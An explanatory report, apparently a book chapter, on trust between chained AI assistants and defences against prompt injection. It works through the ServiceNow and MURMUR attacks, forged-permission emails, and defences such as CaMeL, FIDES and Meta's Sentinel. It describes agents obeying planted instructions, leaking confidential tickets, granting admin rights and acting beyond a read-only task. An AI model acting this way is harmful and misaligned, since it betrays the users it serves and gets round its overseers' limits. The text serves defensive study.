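### A stranger's text from a friend's account

Ben has at least read any message he types himself, but a message his assistant writes may include text he has never seen, which the assistant picked up from an email, a shared file or its own memory. Because the message comes from Ben's account, it passes every check on the sender, and Ana may wrongly assume the words are his.

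One safeguard is to give every piece of text an integrity label, a mark that records how far the reader can trust it, and to apply this rule whenever an assistant produces something new:

label of the output = the lowest label among its inputs

An output is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy input. According to Columbia's slide, a whole network of trust is likewise only as secure as its weakest link.

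Suppose three people each have an assistant that assigns a label of 3 to what its own user typed, 2 to what a known contact typed and 1 to everything else. Ana, one of the three, has authorised her assistant to pay small deposits if the payment details have a label of at least 2. A stranger's web page recommends a restaurant and gives a false account number for deposits.

| What happens | What the assistant read | Label under the rule | Label if it looks only at the sender |
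|---|---|---|---|
| Priya's assistant recommends the restaurant to Ben | Priya's request (3), the web page (1) | 1 | 2, because Priya is Ben's friend |
| Ben's assistant passes the recommendation to Ana | Ben's request (3), Priya's message (1) | 1 | 2, because Ben is Ana's friend |
| Ana's assistant prepares the deposit | Ana's request (3), Ben's message (1) | 1, so it shows Ana the details and stops | 2, so it pays |

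The false number gained credibility when it first passed from one person's assistant to another's, because Ben's assistant judged the message by Priya's name. This happened even though nobody in the chain lied and no account was compromised.

Passing a message through more friends' assistants never raises its label; somebody has to check it. If Ben phones the restaurant and types the account number himself, Ana has Ben's own word for it, so a label of 2 is fair. Ordinary software can also reduce a message to a fixed form, such as a date, which leaves no room for hidden instructions, though the date may still be false.

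The rule is hard to apply because a model mixes everything in its input, and software can record which texts were there but not which of them influenced the answer. The safe assumption is that all of them did, so a single newsletter can lower the trust level of a whole session's output to 1. Some systems avoid this by keeping outside text away from the part that makes decisions.

The other difficulty is that the label on Ben's message comes from Ben's assistant. An attacker who has captured that assistant can attach any label, so the label is itself a kind of recommendation. Ana's assistant should therefore let an incoming label lower its estimate but never raise it, and should give a 1 to any unlabeled message from an assistant.

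### What a chain of good links is worth

Suppose that each assistant in a chain passes information on correctly 95% of the time. If the failures are independent, so that one assistant's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely, the chance that four in a row all get it right is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

With fourteen links, the chance falls below half.

An experiment in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) produced a result close to what this arithmetic predicts. The team succeeded only if all ten agents chose correctly, though the agents did not form a chain. Each agent was right 96% of the time, which implies a joint success rate of 66.5%. The researchers observed 68.9%, with a spread of 3.8 points across three runs.

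The 81% figure assumes that the four failures are independent, but it is close to the worst case even without that assumption. The chain is sound 80% of the time if the failures never coincide and 95% of the time if they always do.

Independence matters far more when Ana relies on one assistant to catch another's mistakes. Two independent checkers that each miss 5% of bad messages will both miss only 0.25% of them. If they run on the same model, they could miss the same messages, up to the full 5%.

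The 95% is an average over ordinary messages. An attacker can look for a message in the other 5% and send it every time, so none of these figures gives the chance of surviving an attack.

### Salesloft Drift

In August 2025, thieves exploited a chain of delegated authority on a large scale through Drift, a chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its maker, Salesloft, let customers connect it to services such as Salesforce, where companies keep client records. Drift held the OAuth tokens for those connections.

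According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025 and downloaded code from it. They then got into Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud service and took customers' tokens. From 8 to 18 August they used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thieves mainly wanted credentials. The thieves searched the stolen records for passwords and access keys that might open more systems. They also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

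The Salesloft Drift breach shows how trust can spread without anyone agreeing to it. Each customer had decided to trust Drift with a token, but also depended on the security of Salesloft's GitHub account, which it could not inspect. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* reported in September that Salesloft had not explained how the intruders got into that account or from there to the tokens. The breach is not evidence about prompt injection, because nobody had to trick the chat agent.

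The Drift theft seems to have led to further breaches through Gainsight, another company whose software connects to Salesforce. Gainsight acknowledged on 3 September that intruders had breached it with tokens from the theft. In November, according to Unit 42, a criminal group claimed to have used secrets from the same theft to reach 285 more Salesforce accounts through Gainsight. TechRadar's *Google security experts say Gainsight hacks may have left hundreds of companies* reports that Google put the number of accounts possibly affected at more than 200.

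Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. Salesloft at first indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe, but on 28 August Google advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September, replaced its credentials, reduced internal privileges and brought the service back on 16 September. Some customers had connected other services with API keys, which work like long-lived passwords, and had to revoke the keys themselves.

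Checking where requests came from at the second link might have helped. Salesloft told customers that genuine Drift traffic came only from a published list of internet addresses. A service that refused Drift's tokens from any other address would have blocked the thieves' requests, at least until they found a way to send them from Drift's own servers.

### ServiceNow's teams of agents

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle internal requests, such as tickets to the IT department. Its AI agents can call on each other when one can't finish a task alone. Aaron Costello of AppOmni, which sells security for business software, found that text written by an outsider could exploit this feature (The Hacker News, November 2025).

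Costello created a user who could write tickets but could not read other people's, and hid instructions in one of that user's tickets. An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the ticket. That agent's job was only to read and summarise, but it enlisted a second agent that could edit records. The second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the low-privileged user's ticket, where the user could read them. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights and to email records to an outside address. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout.

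The agents could do this because they ran with the authority of the administrator who had started the task, regardless of who had written the ticket. The default settings also put agents in the same team and let them find each other, often without the administrator realising. ServiceNow replied that the system was working as intended and clarified its documentation instead of issuing a patch. AppOmni recommends requiring human approval for powerful tools and separating agents into small teams, each with one job.

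A stricter fix, based on the integrity-label rule, would have limited the agents to permissions that both the administrator and the writer of the ticket held. They could not then have opened the confidential ticket, but they could still have categorised the one they were asked about.

AppOmni described a demonstration and reported no victims. The finding is easily confused with CVE-2025-12420, a second ServiceNow flaw that AppOmni discovered, which could have let outsiders impersonate users. ServiceNow did patch that flaw in October 2025, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*.

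### One agent with several users

When a group shares a single agent, for example in a workplace chat channel, the chain of trust runs inside the agent, because everyone in the channel may instruct it and it keeps all their instructions in the same conversation history. *MURMUR* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) studied what it calls cross-user poisoning, in which one member sets a rule that the agent later applies to everyone else.

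They first tried it on two real products, Continua and ElizaOS, on a private chat server where they controlled every account. Continua put an attacker's link into another user's reminder, and ElizaOS transferred cryptocurrency to another user's account.

To measure the problem, the researchers built simulated groups of users from 111 tasks set in an airline, an office and a Slack channel. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's chosen action while serving someone else. These are the average success rates with one attacker and one other task, before and after the researchers added a commercial filter that screens messages for injected instructions.

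| Model | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.9% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.4% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 51.0% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 18.8% | 6.8% |

The same models resisted ordinary indirect prompt injection almost completely. In the Slack setting with Claude Sonnet 4, instructions hidden in outside content worked 1% of the time, while instructions from another user worked 98% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the ordinary attacks were standard ones from a 2024 test. But a large gap makes sense, because developers train models to distrust instructions in documents, while a shared agent is supposed to obey its users. Patlan and colleagues attribute the failure to models distinguishing users from documents much better than they distinguish one user from another.

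The effects also lasted. The researchers ran five tasks at once, and in most runs where the attack worked at all, it affected at least four of the tasks. Members can also cause problems without meaning to. If someone asks the agent to always copy in their manager, it may do so for the whole team.

As a fix, the researchers used a small model to sort users by task and showed the agent only the history for the current task. With GPT-4.1, this cut the attack's success to zero in all three settings. It also cut the share of Slack tasks that the agent completed from 81.3% to 66.7%, because the sorting sometimes withheld history that a user needed. Task completion in the other two settings changed by about three points or less, rising in one and falling in the other. Sorting doesn't help against an attacker who is working on the same task as the victim.

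These models are more than a year old, so the rates are a poor guide to current products, but the design problem remains wherever several people's instructions share one history. Similarly, an agent with stored memories can retrieve one user's notes while answering another. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which separating each user's notes, or checking who owned a note before using it, blocked such leaks.

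### Dinner for six

Ana can limit how far trust carries in three practical ways. Her assistant can stop authority at one hop, acting only on requests from people it deals with directly, and only about their own affairs. It can require fresh authorisation each time a job passes to another assistant. Or it can accept information from further away if it comes with its provenance, a record of where it came from and who handled it.

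Suppose she wants to arrange a dinner with Ben, Priya and three other friends. They need a date and a restaurant, and the restaurant requires a €60 deposit and a list of allergies.

Stopping at one hop works well for choosing the date. Ana's assistant asks each of the five others for free evenings, and each answers only for its own user. If Ben's assistant adds that Priya can't do Thursday, Ana's assistant ignores this and asks Priya's. This takes five conversations, compared with fifteen if all six assistants talked to each other. A group chat isn't obviously better, since *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) found that agents arranging meetings by group message tended to talk over each other as the group grew, and one kept asking for availability that another had already given.

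Ana's assistant is now in contact with everybody, so it could pass one guest's hostile text to the other four. She can prevent that by having it forward only dates and the restaurant's name. The one-hop limit is a nuisance if a guest is Ben's new partner, whom Ana has never met. Ben can introduce them, but Ana has to approve the new contact before her assistant deals with it.

Asking for fresh authorisation is tedious when choosing the date. If each of the five guests has to approve sharing their free evenings and then approve the chosen one, they give ten approvals, and a change of date adds five more. People also approve things they shouldn't, as Yan's experiment showed. For the deposit, though, Ana only has to approve once, which is little trouble after she has confirmed the account with the restaurant.

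Provenance is most useful for choosing the restaurant. If Ben's and Priya's assistants both recommend the same place, the record can show that both got the recommendation from one web page, which means Ana has one stranger's opinion rather than two independent ones. Partly for this reason, Jøsang wants recommendations to rest on first-hand experience, and prefers that people pass on someone else's recommendation unaltered instead of turning it into their own. The record also helps with allergies. If Ben's assistant reports that Priya can eat nuts, and the record shows that the assistant inferred this from an old email, Ana's assistant should ask Priya.

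| | Finding a date | Choosing a restaurant | Paying the deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at one hop | Works, with five conversations | Loses tips from friends of friends | Blocks a payment that a guest's assistant requests |
| Authorise each hop afresh | Ten approvals or more | Little help, since approval doesn't reveal where a tip came from | Works, with one approval |
| Carry provenance | More than the task needs | Works, and exposes tips that share a source | Shows where the account number came from, but not whether it is right |

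Recording provenance takes away some privacy, because a full record would show Ana who has been writing to whom. PGP removes a user's trust ratings from any key the user sends to someone else, and Finney gives a similar reason, which is that people might take offence at a low rating or feel pressed to give a high one. For a dinner, it would probably be enough to record that a tip came from a web page, without naming everyone who passed it on.

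Ana can combine methods over the evening. She can stop authority at one hop throughout, let restaurant tips travel further if they carry their source, and approve the deposit herself. Jøsang distinguishes how reliable something is from whether to depend on it. His example is an old rope that a person would refuse to use in a fire drill but would use in a real fire. Ben's assistant may be equally reliable about dates and account numbers, but Ana can choose to depend on it only for dates, because a wrong date is easy to correct.

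## Keeping outside text from steering the assistant's actions

An integrity label can show that Ben's message contains a stranger's text, but the model in Ana's assistant still reads that text before deciding what to do. Developers train models to ignore instructions in outside text, which makes bad actions less likely. They also build systems that limit the harm a fooled model can do, and these can rule out some actions altogether. Most vendors now do some of both.

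### Training models to resist

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions planted in emails, web pages and files by giving it examples and rewarding it for continuing with the user's task. People can write these attacks, as can another model, such as OpenAI's GPT-Red.

How well a trained model appears to resist depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it compared the model with OpenAI's and Google's on a set of strong attacks from the security company Gray Swan. These are the approximate shares of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded:

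| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5% | 34% | 63% |
| GPT-5.1 | 13% | 58% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13% | 61% | 92% |

If each attempt on Claude had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker would have succeeded at least once about 40% of the time with ten attempts and more than 99% of the time with a hundred. The actual rate for a hundred attempts was much lower, so attacks probably almost always failed in some scenarios and succeeded within a few attempts in others. An attacker who can email Ana for free has no reason to stop at one attempt, so the right-hand column is closer to her situation than the left. The comparison has limits, though, because all three companies have since replaced these models and Anthropic was comparing its own product with its rivals'.

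None of the 720 attempts in the more recent test of Claude succeeded, but the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be as high as about 0.4%. The test covered coding agents with an automatic reviewer switched on, so it doesn't show how much of the resistance came from training. Other developers claim less resistance for their models. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* acknowledges that the original Muse Spark model, like many of its peers, is susceptible to adaptive prompt injection when it works as an agent. Adaptive attackers change their attacks in response to how a defence behaves, and they have defeated many published defences that did well against a fixed list of attacks.

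### The argument that injection may never go away

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that such training has the wrong target because it treats an injection as an instruction hidden in data. In the paper's example, an email asks for a travel refund and mentions that the head of department has approved it. The email's wording may be fine, and the important question is whether the approval is real. An assistant that ignores every such statement will also ignore the true ones.

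They borrow a theory of privacy called contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. It judges a flow of information by five things: who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it may be passed on. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five to an assistant's actions, with the last one becoming the authority that the user has delegated. Their argument then goes like this:

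1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on facts about the sender, the recipient, the user's wishes and so on.
2. An attacker can supply a false version of any of these facts that would make the action appropriate if it were true.
3. The assistant can check some claims, but others remain unverifiable when it has to decide.
4. Take two situations that look identical to the assistant. In one the claim is true and it should act, and in the other an attacker made the claim up.
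5. Because the assistant has the same information in both, it must be equally likely to act in both.

If p is the chance that the assistant acts, then:

chance of obeying the attacker = p

chance of refusing the honest request = 1 − p

The two always add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other. Training can't change this, because the information needed to tell the two situations apart is missing.

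Checking the facts may not be enough either. An email might ask the assistant to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday. If that is true, confirming serves the user. But an attacker can make the same appeal to the user's interests, and the assistant can't tell the two emails apart.

### What their experiments found

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, which in one version claimed that the assistant already had permission to act. Two of Meta's classifiers for detecting injections scored 0.43 and 0.59 on these emails, using a measure on which a useless classifier would score 0.5 and a perfect one 1. Neither version contains the kind of text that the classifiers are supposed to catch, which makes the test slightly odd but is also the researchers' point.

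When the open model Llama 3.3 70B acted as an email assistant for a user who had asked only for a summary, it still sent a reply about half the time, whether or not the email claimed permission. SecAlign, a version of the model trained to resist prompt injection, sent a reply more than 85% of the time. On a separate set of 4,300 ordinary injections, neither model sent anything, but SecAlign reported only 54.6% of them to the user as suspicious, compared with 89.8% for the original. So training a model to disregard planted instructions can also make it worse at warning people about them. These results come from one open model and one training method, and the large vendors' methods may not have the same side effect.

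For the main attack, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write emails to an assistant that ran on the same model and again had permission only to read. The attacking model could see the assistant's standing instructions and had up to 45 attempts at each of 150 scenarios. It got the assistant to send an email in 96.7% of them, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. Most often, the successful emails contained a forged earlier message from the user. The researchers then sent the best emails unchanged to other companies' models.

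They also ran two tests without an attacker. In one, the user had delegated a certain kind of task to the assistant, and someone then asked for something the delegation didn't cover. In the other, a colleague's email combined a request the assistant was allowed to carry out with one that needed the user's approval.

| How often the assistant did what it should not | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
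|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails refined against Claude | 96.7% | 63.3% | 89.3% | 92.6% |
| Request outside the delegated task, no earlier exchanges | 29.9% | 36.2% | Not tested | 32.2% |
| The same, after earlier exchanges | 7.0% | 24.5% | Not tested | 24.2% |
| Forbidden request alongside a permitted one | 6% | 34% | 65% | Not tested |
| The same, with the limit stated | 0% | 0% | 12% | Not tested |

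The attacking model refined its emails against Claude, and the other models only received copies, so the top row doesn't rank the models. The last two rows are more useful to Ana because they show that one sentence telling the assistant that messages to outsiders need her approval removed the problem for two of the three models.

### Replies to the argument

The word "may" in the title matters because, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out, their proof doesn't establish that two indistinguishable situations will always exist. That depends on what the assistant can verify, and a defender can often give it more ways to verify things. For instance, most of the successful emails relied on a forged message from the user, and ordinary software could check Ana's sent mail to see whether she wrote it. The assistant in the experiment had no such check, so the 96.7% measures how well a model judges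 a forgery by reading it. A product that checks where text came from should do better.

A check like that separates the true claim from the false one, so the proof no longer applies to that pair. The researchers accept this but answer that attackers can invent unlimited contexts, while each check covers only some of them. The assistant can also settle many cases by asking the user, but then it is no longer fully autonomous, and the researchers' conclusion is about fully autonomous assistants.

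The best policy also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose that one in a thousand unverifiable requests is hostile. An assistant that grants them all makes one mistake in a thousand, and one that refuses them all makes 999. Granting them all is better unless the hostile request does at least 999 times as much damage as refusing an honest one. A hostile request to confirm a meeting almost certainly doesn't do that much damage, but one to change a supplier's bank account easily could. The trade-off may be unavoidable, but Ana can set it differently for each kind of action, as long as something other than the model enforces her choice.

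### AgentDojo

Most of the systems designed to enforce such choices have been tested on AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates an office with email, a calendar and files, a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel agency. It combines 97 ordinary tasks, such as finding a free time and inviting someone, with attackers' goals, such as forwarding a confidential message. This makes 629 security cases, in which the planted text sits where the agent will read it during the task.

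AgentDojo measures three things: how many tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking, how many it completes under attack, and how often the attacker's goal is achieved. All three are needed, because an agent that refuses every task gets a perfect security score, and an agent that obeys the attacker and then finishes the user's task still scores well on completion.

AgentDojo uses ordinary software to check whether an attack worked by looking at what changed in the simulated accounts, without relying on a model's judgement. But anyone designing a defence can study the attacks beforehand, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that tests of this type mostly use explicit hostile instructions, which trained models recognise best. A low attack success rate on AgentDojo is therefore much better evidence for a system whose rules make the action impossible than for a model that has learned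 to notice suspicious wording.

### One email task under CaMeL

CaMeL is the best-known system of the first kind. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, most of them at Google, described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It uses two models and an interpreter, a program that carries out a plan one step at a time.

Suppose Ana tells her assistant, "Send Ben the document he asked for in his last email." The document is a delivery schedule, which her company lets its suppliers read.

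1. Planning. The first model receives Ana's sentence and a list of available tools, and nothing else. It writes a short program: find Ben's last email, get the name of the document he wants, find that file, and send it to the address for Ben in Ana's contacts.
2. Fetching. The interpreter runs the first line and gets the email. It records that the text came from Ben's address. The planning model never sees the email.
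3. Reading. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the name of a document. The interpreter stores the name as a value in the program, much as a spreadsheet stores a number in a cell.
4. Finding the file. The interpreter fetches the delivery schedule and records who is allowed to read it.
5. Checking. Before sending, the interpreter applies a policy that somebody wrote in advance. Here the policy allows a file to go only to people who may already read it. Ben may, so the email goes out. If he were not on the list, the interpreter would stop and ask Ana.

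Suppose Ben's email contains hidden instructions to send the payroll file to a stranger. The program has no step that does this, and the email can't add one, because the planning model finished writing the program before the interpreter fetched the email. The program takes the recipient's address from Ana's contacts.

The hidden text can still cause the second model to return "payroll" as the document's name. The program would then fetch the payroll file and try to send it to Ben, so CaMeL needs the policy check as well as the fixed plan. Ben isn't allowed to read the payroll file, so the interpreter stops. If the second model returned the name of some other file that suppliers may read, Ben would get the wrong document.

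On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, while the same kind of agent without them completed 84%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens on a typical task, so it costs more to run. Its guarantees extend only to what its policies cover. A hostile email can still make the second model write a false summary, and Barracuda found criminals using injection this way in phishing emails.

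Some tasks don't suit CaMeL. If Ana asks her assistant to deal with whatever is in her inbox, the planning model can't write the program without knowing what the emails contain. The travel refund poses the same problem because the right action depends on an approval that arrives by email. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian criticise this kind of isolation for preventing the action even when the approval is genuine. A CaMeL policy can refer the decision to the user, but users will tolerate only a limited number of questions.

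### FIDES and later designs

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a more flexible approach from Microsoft. The model chooses each action after getting the result of the previous one, as ordinary agents do, instead of writing the whole plan in advance. Software gives every piece of data an integrity label, which follows the lowest-label rule, and a label for who may see it.

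When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES can put it in a named container and show the model only the name. The model can pass the container to another tool without reading the text. It can also send a separate model a narrow question about the contents, such as whether an email mentions a date, and accept only a yes or no. If the model opens the container, its context gets the text's lower trust label.

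FIDES checks two policies before the assistant acts. The assistant may take an action with consequences only if untrusted text did not influence the decision, and it may send data only to people allowed to see it. In the task above, Ana's assistant could send Ben the schedule as long as the email stayed in its container. Once the model had read the email directly, FIDES would block the assistant from sending the schedule or refer the decision to Ana.

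CaMeL fixes the sequence of actions before any outside text arrives, while FIDES lets the assistant adapt until it reads untrusted text. FIDES suits tasks in which the next step depends on the last result. Costa and colleagues also tested it on AgentDojo, where hiding text in containers let the agent complete a wider range of tasks securely.

Work in 2026 has tried to extend these ideas to assistants that operate a screen, which is harder because an assistant has to look at a page to know where to click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has the planning model write a plan with branches for what might appear. It kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks. That is a much larger loss than CaMeL's seven points on AgentDojo, and it affects the kind of browsing that companies advertise for consumer assistants. An attacker who controls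 the page can also still influence which branch the assistant takes, for example by displaying a fake button.

IronCurtain, a research prototype of a personal agent, has the model write a program. A trusted process checks each call the program makes and allows it, denies it or refers it to a person. This process has access to the call's details, such as an email's recipient and subject. Unlike CaMeL's planner, an agent built this way may have read hostile text before writing its program, so more depends on the trusted process applying the right rules.

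### Muse

Meta's Muse is the most widely used assistant whose maker has described this sort of protection in detail. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), a Meta vice president explains that the company trained the model to be aware of prompt injection but designed the rest of the system on the assumption that the agent may be under attack.

Muse runs inside a sealed-off part of the user's virtual machine, which Meta calls the runtime cell. The cell contains the agent's software, the user's working files and any programs that Muse runs. It has its own file system, and a program with full control inside it has no special privileges outside. The services that protect the user run on the same machine but outside the cell. One uses separate models and classifiers to inspect the main model's inputs and outputs. Another stores the passwords and access tokens, which Muse can use without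 seeing.

According to Meta's launch announcement (2026), a process named Sentinel, also outside the cell, must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) explains that Sentinel looks for an existing policy that permits the action and, if there isn't one, sends the user a notification asking for approval. The request therefore comes from Sentinel, and Sheasha writes that the agent can't override it. This is an important difference from an assistant that decides for itself when to ask. Pogorelec (2026), in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*, reports that Meta also designed its newer Muse Wonder models to check with users before important actions. This helps, but a hostile email could persuade the model that no check is needed.

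Sentinel may also take account of what Muse has read. Vellum, which sells a competing assistant, says Sentinel marks any process that has taken in untrusted content and then requires human approval for that process's external actions. If so, Muse follows a rule much like FIDES's and roughly in line with Meta's own Rule of Two. A competitor's description is weak evidence of how Sentinel works, though Vellum has no obvious reason to overstate what it does.

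Meta calls Sentinel an "agent", while SiliconANGLE's description suggests something closer to a set of rules. An assessment of Muse should establish how much of Sentinel is a model and how much is rules, because only a model could be swayed by an attacker's persuasion.

Meta pays outside researchers to look for flaws. The programme offers up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user, and up to $300,000 for the most serious findings. These large sums suggest that Meta expects some injections to work, but they don't indicate how many have.

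### Flaws in Muse

*Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026), which draws on internal posts and an anonymous source at Meta, reports that Meta's engineers found several ways to break out of the virtual machine in the weeks before the launch on 8 September. Some were in the Linux software that Meta uses to run the virtual machine. According to the source, at least one could have let an ordinary Muse user reach sensitive internal databases. These flaws were in the outer barrier, which separates a user's machine from everything else at Meta, including other users' machines.

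The engineers started an urgent repair effort on 27 August. It lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends", so some of the work probably continued after the launch. They reduced what Muse's machines could reach inside Meta and restricted the network addresses the machines could contact. The source complained of "half-baked protections" and said that many senior engineers considered a massive data breach inevitable. A Meta spokesperson told Koebler that the company was proud of its work to make Muse safe, secure and private. Security teams are supposed to find such flaws before a launch, and Koebler notes that a last-minute push isn't necessarily unusual. The claim that the fixes had to fit the launch date is more worrying, but it comes from one person.

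Outside researchers found more after the launch:

- In September, Patrick Wardle showed that malicious software already running on a Mac could capture the token that controls the user's Muse. As Columbus (2026), in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*, reports, Wardle used a compromised session to get the location of a linked iPhone. Meta fixed the app within a day.
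- Another researcher reported a flaw through the bounty programme that could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine, including emails and files. Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026) adds that Meta first rated it at the third-highest of five levels of severity, and was adding a clearer safety warning to the product.

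Neither report describes a prompt injection. In Wardle's attack, the attacker took over the user's side of the connection, so there was no need to fool the model or get past Sentinel. A system that relies on the user's approval also depends on the security of the device they use to give it.

In internal posts from November, reported in Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026), Meta employees described a different kind of problem. One employee's Muse gave him two bank balances during a chat about fishing weather. He had never connected a bank account and feared that the balances were someone else's. Muse had also given people made-up information about purchases, so it may have invented the balances, in which case it hadn't leaked anyone's data. Another employee's Muse reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service.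 A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. According to Constantin's *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (2026), Meta described the mishaps as isolated incidents.

The Signal case shows a limit of Muse's design, even though no attacker was involved. Sentinel controls what leaves the machine but does much less about what comes in. A permission that is on by default never triggers a request for approval. The sister, who had chosen an encrypted service, had no say either.

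Meta's policies forbid staff to look inside users' machines, but SiliconANGLE reports that a Meta executive told Wired the company technically could. Meta has promised a version later in 2026 that encrypts the whole machine with a key only the user holds. This would protect users from Meta and from anyone who broke into Meta's systems, but not from a hostile email, which the assistant would decrypt and read like any other.

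### Limits on outbound connections

An assistant that can't send data anywhere can't leak it, whatever it has read. This limit has to be enforced outside the part of the system that an attacker may control, which is why Muse's limit is enforced outside the cell. If the assistant could change its own network settings, an attacker could email it instructions to remove the limit.

The strictest version removes the connection altogether. In one of three isolation methods Anthropic describes for its Claude products, code from the ordinary chat service runs in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. Files there last only for the session, and Claude can't access the user's own files. Anthropic calls the possible damage minimal but acknowledges that this setup also restricts what Claude can do. A personal assistant needs lasting access to mail and files, so a list of approved destinations is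 more realistic for Ana.

Such lists can fail, as they did in EchoLeak and ForcedLeak. A more basic problem is that a personal assistant sends data mainly through a service that has to be on the list. Every email Ana's assistant sends goes to her mail provider, whether the recipient is Ben or a thief, so a filter that checks only the network address allows both.

So mail needs a check on the action itself, like the gateway that limits recipients and wording. CaMeL and IronCurtain both check actions this way. Ana could sensibly keep a short list of web addresses the assistant may contact, which stops data leaking through images and links, and set a separate rule for each action that reaches other people. The list is little trouble if she seldom needs the assistant to visit new sites. If she uses the assistant mainly for shopping or research, she would have to keep adding sites, and would be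 better off giving that work to a second assistant with no access to her mail.

### What an approval prompt has to show

All of these systems ask a person about cases their rules don't settle. The person can do better than the software only if the prompt gives them something to judge.

A fixed form filled in by ordinary software is safer than a prompt that the model writes. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that, after a successful attack, Claude's reasoning described the forged permission as something the user had "explicitly stated". If the model wrote a prompt based on that reasoning, Ana would read that she had already agreed, and she might well believe it, since people forget what they have told their assistants.

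This invented example shows what Ana would need if her assistant wanted to send Ben a file.

| What to show | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The action | Send an email with one attachment | "Continue with task?" could mean anything |
| The recipient's full address | Ben's address, with a note that Ana has written to it 40 times | A display name can hide a stranger's address |
| The exact contents | The full message and the file, ready to open | A summary may leave out the part that does the damage |
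| What Ana asked for | "Book a meeting with Ben" | She can see that the attachment has nothing to do with her request |
| Whose text the assistant had read | Ben's email and a web page | She may want to look more closely if a stranger's text was involved |
| How long the approval lasts | This email only | Otherwise one approval may cover many later actions |

The system must then do exactly what the form showed. If the assistant can change the recipient or the attachment after Ana presses "approve", her approval doesn't protect her.

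This is a lot to read for a routine message, which is a good reason to ask less often. Axios reports that Meta's executives knew people might start approving requests reflexively if they were asked about every small action. Muse asks about sensitive actions but goes ahead with less risky ones if the user has authorised them before. Users can limit such an authorisation to one task, service, transaction or period of time.

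### What is known about approval fatigue

People use the term "approval fatigue" for two problems that need separate measurements. The first is that people approve things they shouldn't, and Anthropic's study of developers and Yan's experiment are both good evidence of this. The second is that people get worse at judging requests the more often they are asked. Neither study shows such a decline, but both were too short to rule it out over months of daily use.

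Older research on computer warnings does show a decline. Vance and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), followed people over several weeks and found that they paid less and less attention to warnings that kept appearing. Warnings that changed in appearance held their attention better. An attacker could exploit the decline by waiting until Ana has approved a few hundred harmless emails.

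But approval prompts can work. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, studied more than 25 million browser security warnings. People clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only a third of Firefox's, and a quarter or fewer of either browser's warnings about malicious sites. Design may not explain the whole gap between the browsers, since their users also differed. Still, these rates are strong evidence that people don't ignore all warnings. Approving an assistant's email is a different decision, though, because the user usually wants most of the emails to go out.

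The safest way to reduce permission prompts is to make more actions harmless. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that isolating its coding agent's files and network connections had cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use. A comparable setup for Ana would let the assistant read, search and draft without asking, inside limits that keep the results from leaving, and save the full form for messages to new people, attachments, payments and changes to sharing. If she sees the form three times a week instead of thirty times a day, she is more likely to notice a request that doesn't match what she asked for.

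## Testing an assistant and responding after a compromise

Ana has now limited what her assistant can do, but she still has to find out whether the limits hold and whether the assistant is useful within them. Vendors' published attack success rates are only a starting point, because they describe a model under the vendor's conditions, not an assistant with Ana's connectors, memory and approval settings. *ClawSafety* (2026), a set of 120 attack scenarios for personal agents, also treats safety as a property of the whole deployment and presents its results as one diagnostic tool, not a safety certificate.

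### A test in a dummy account

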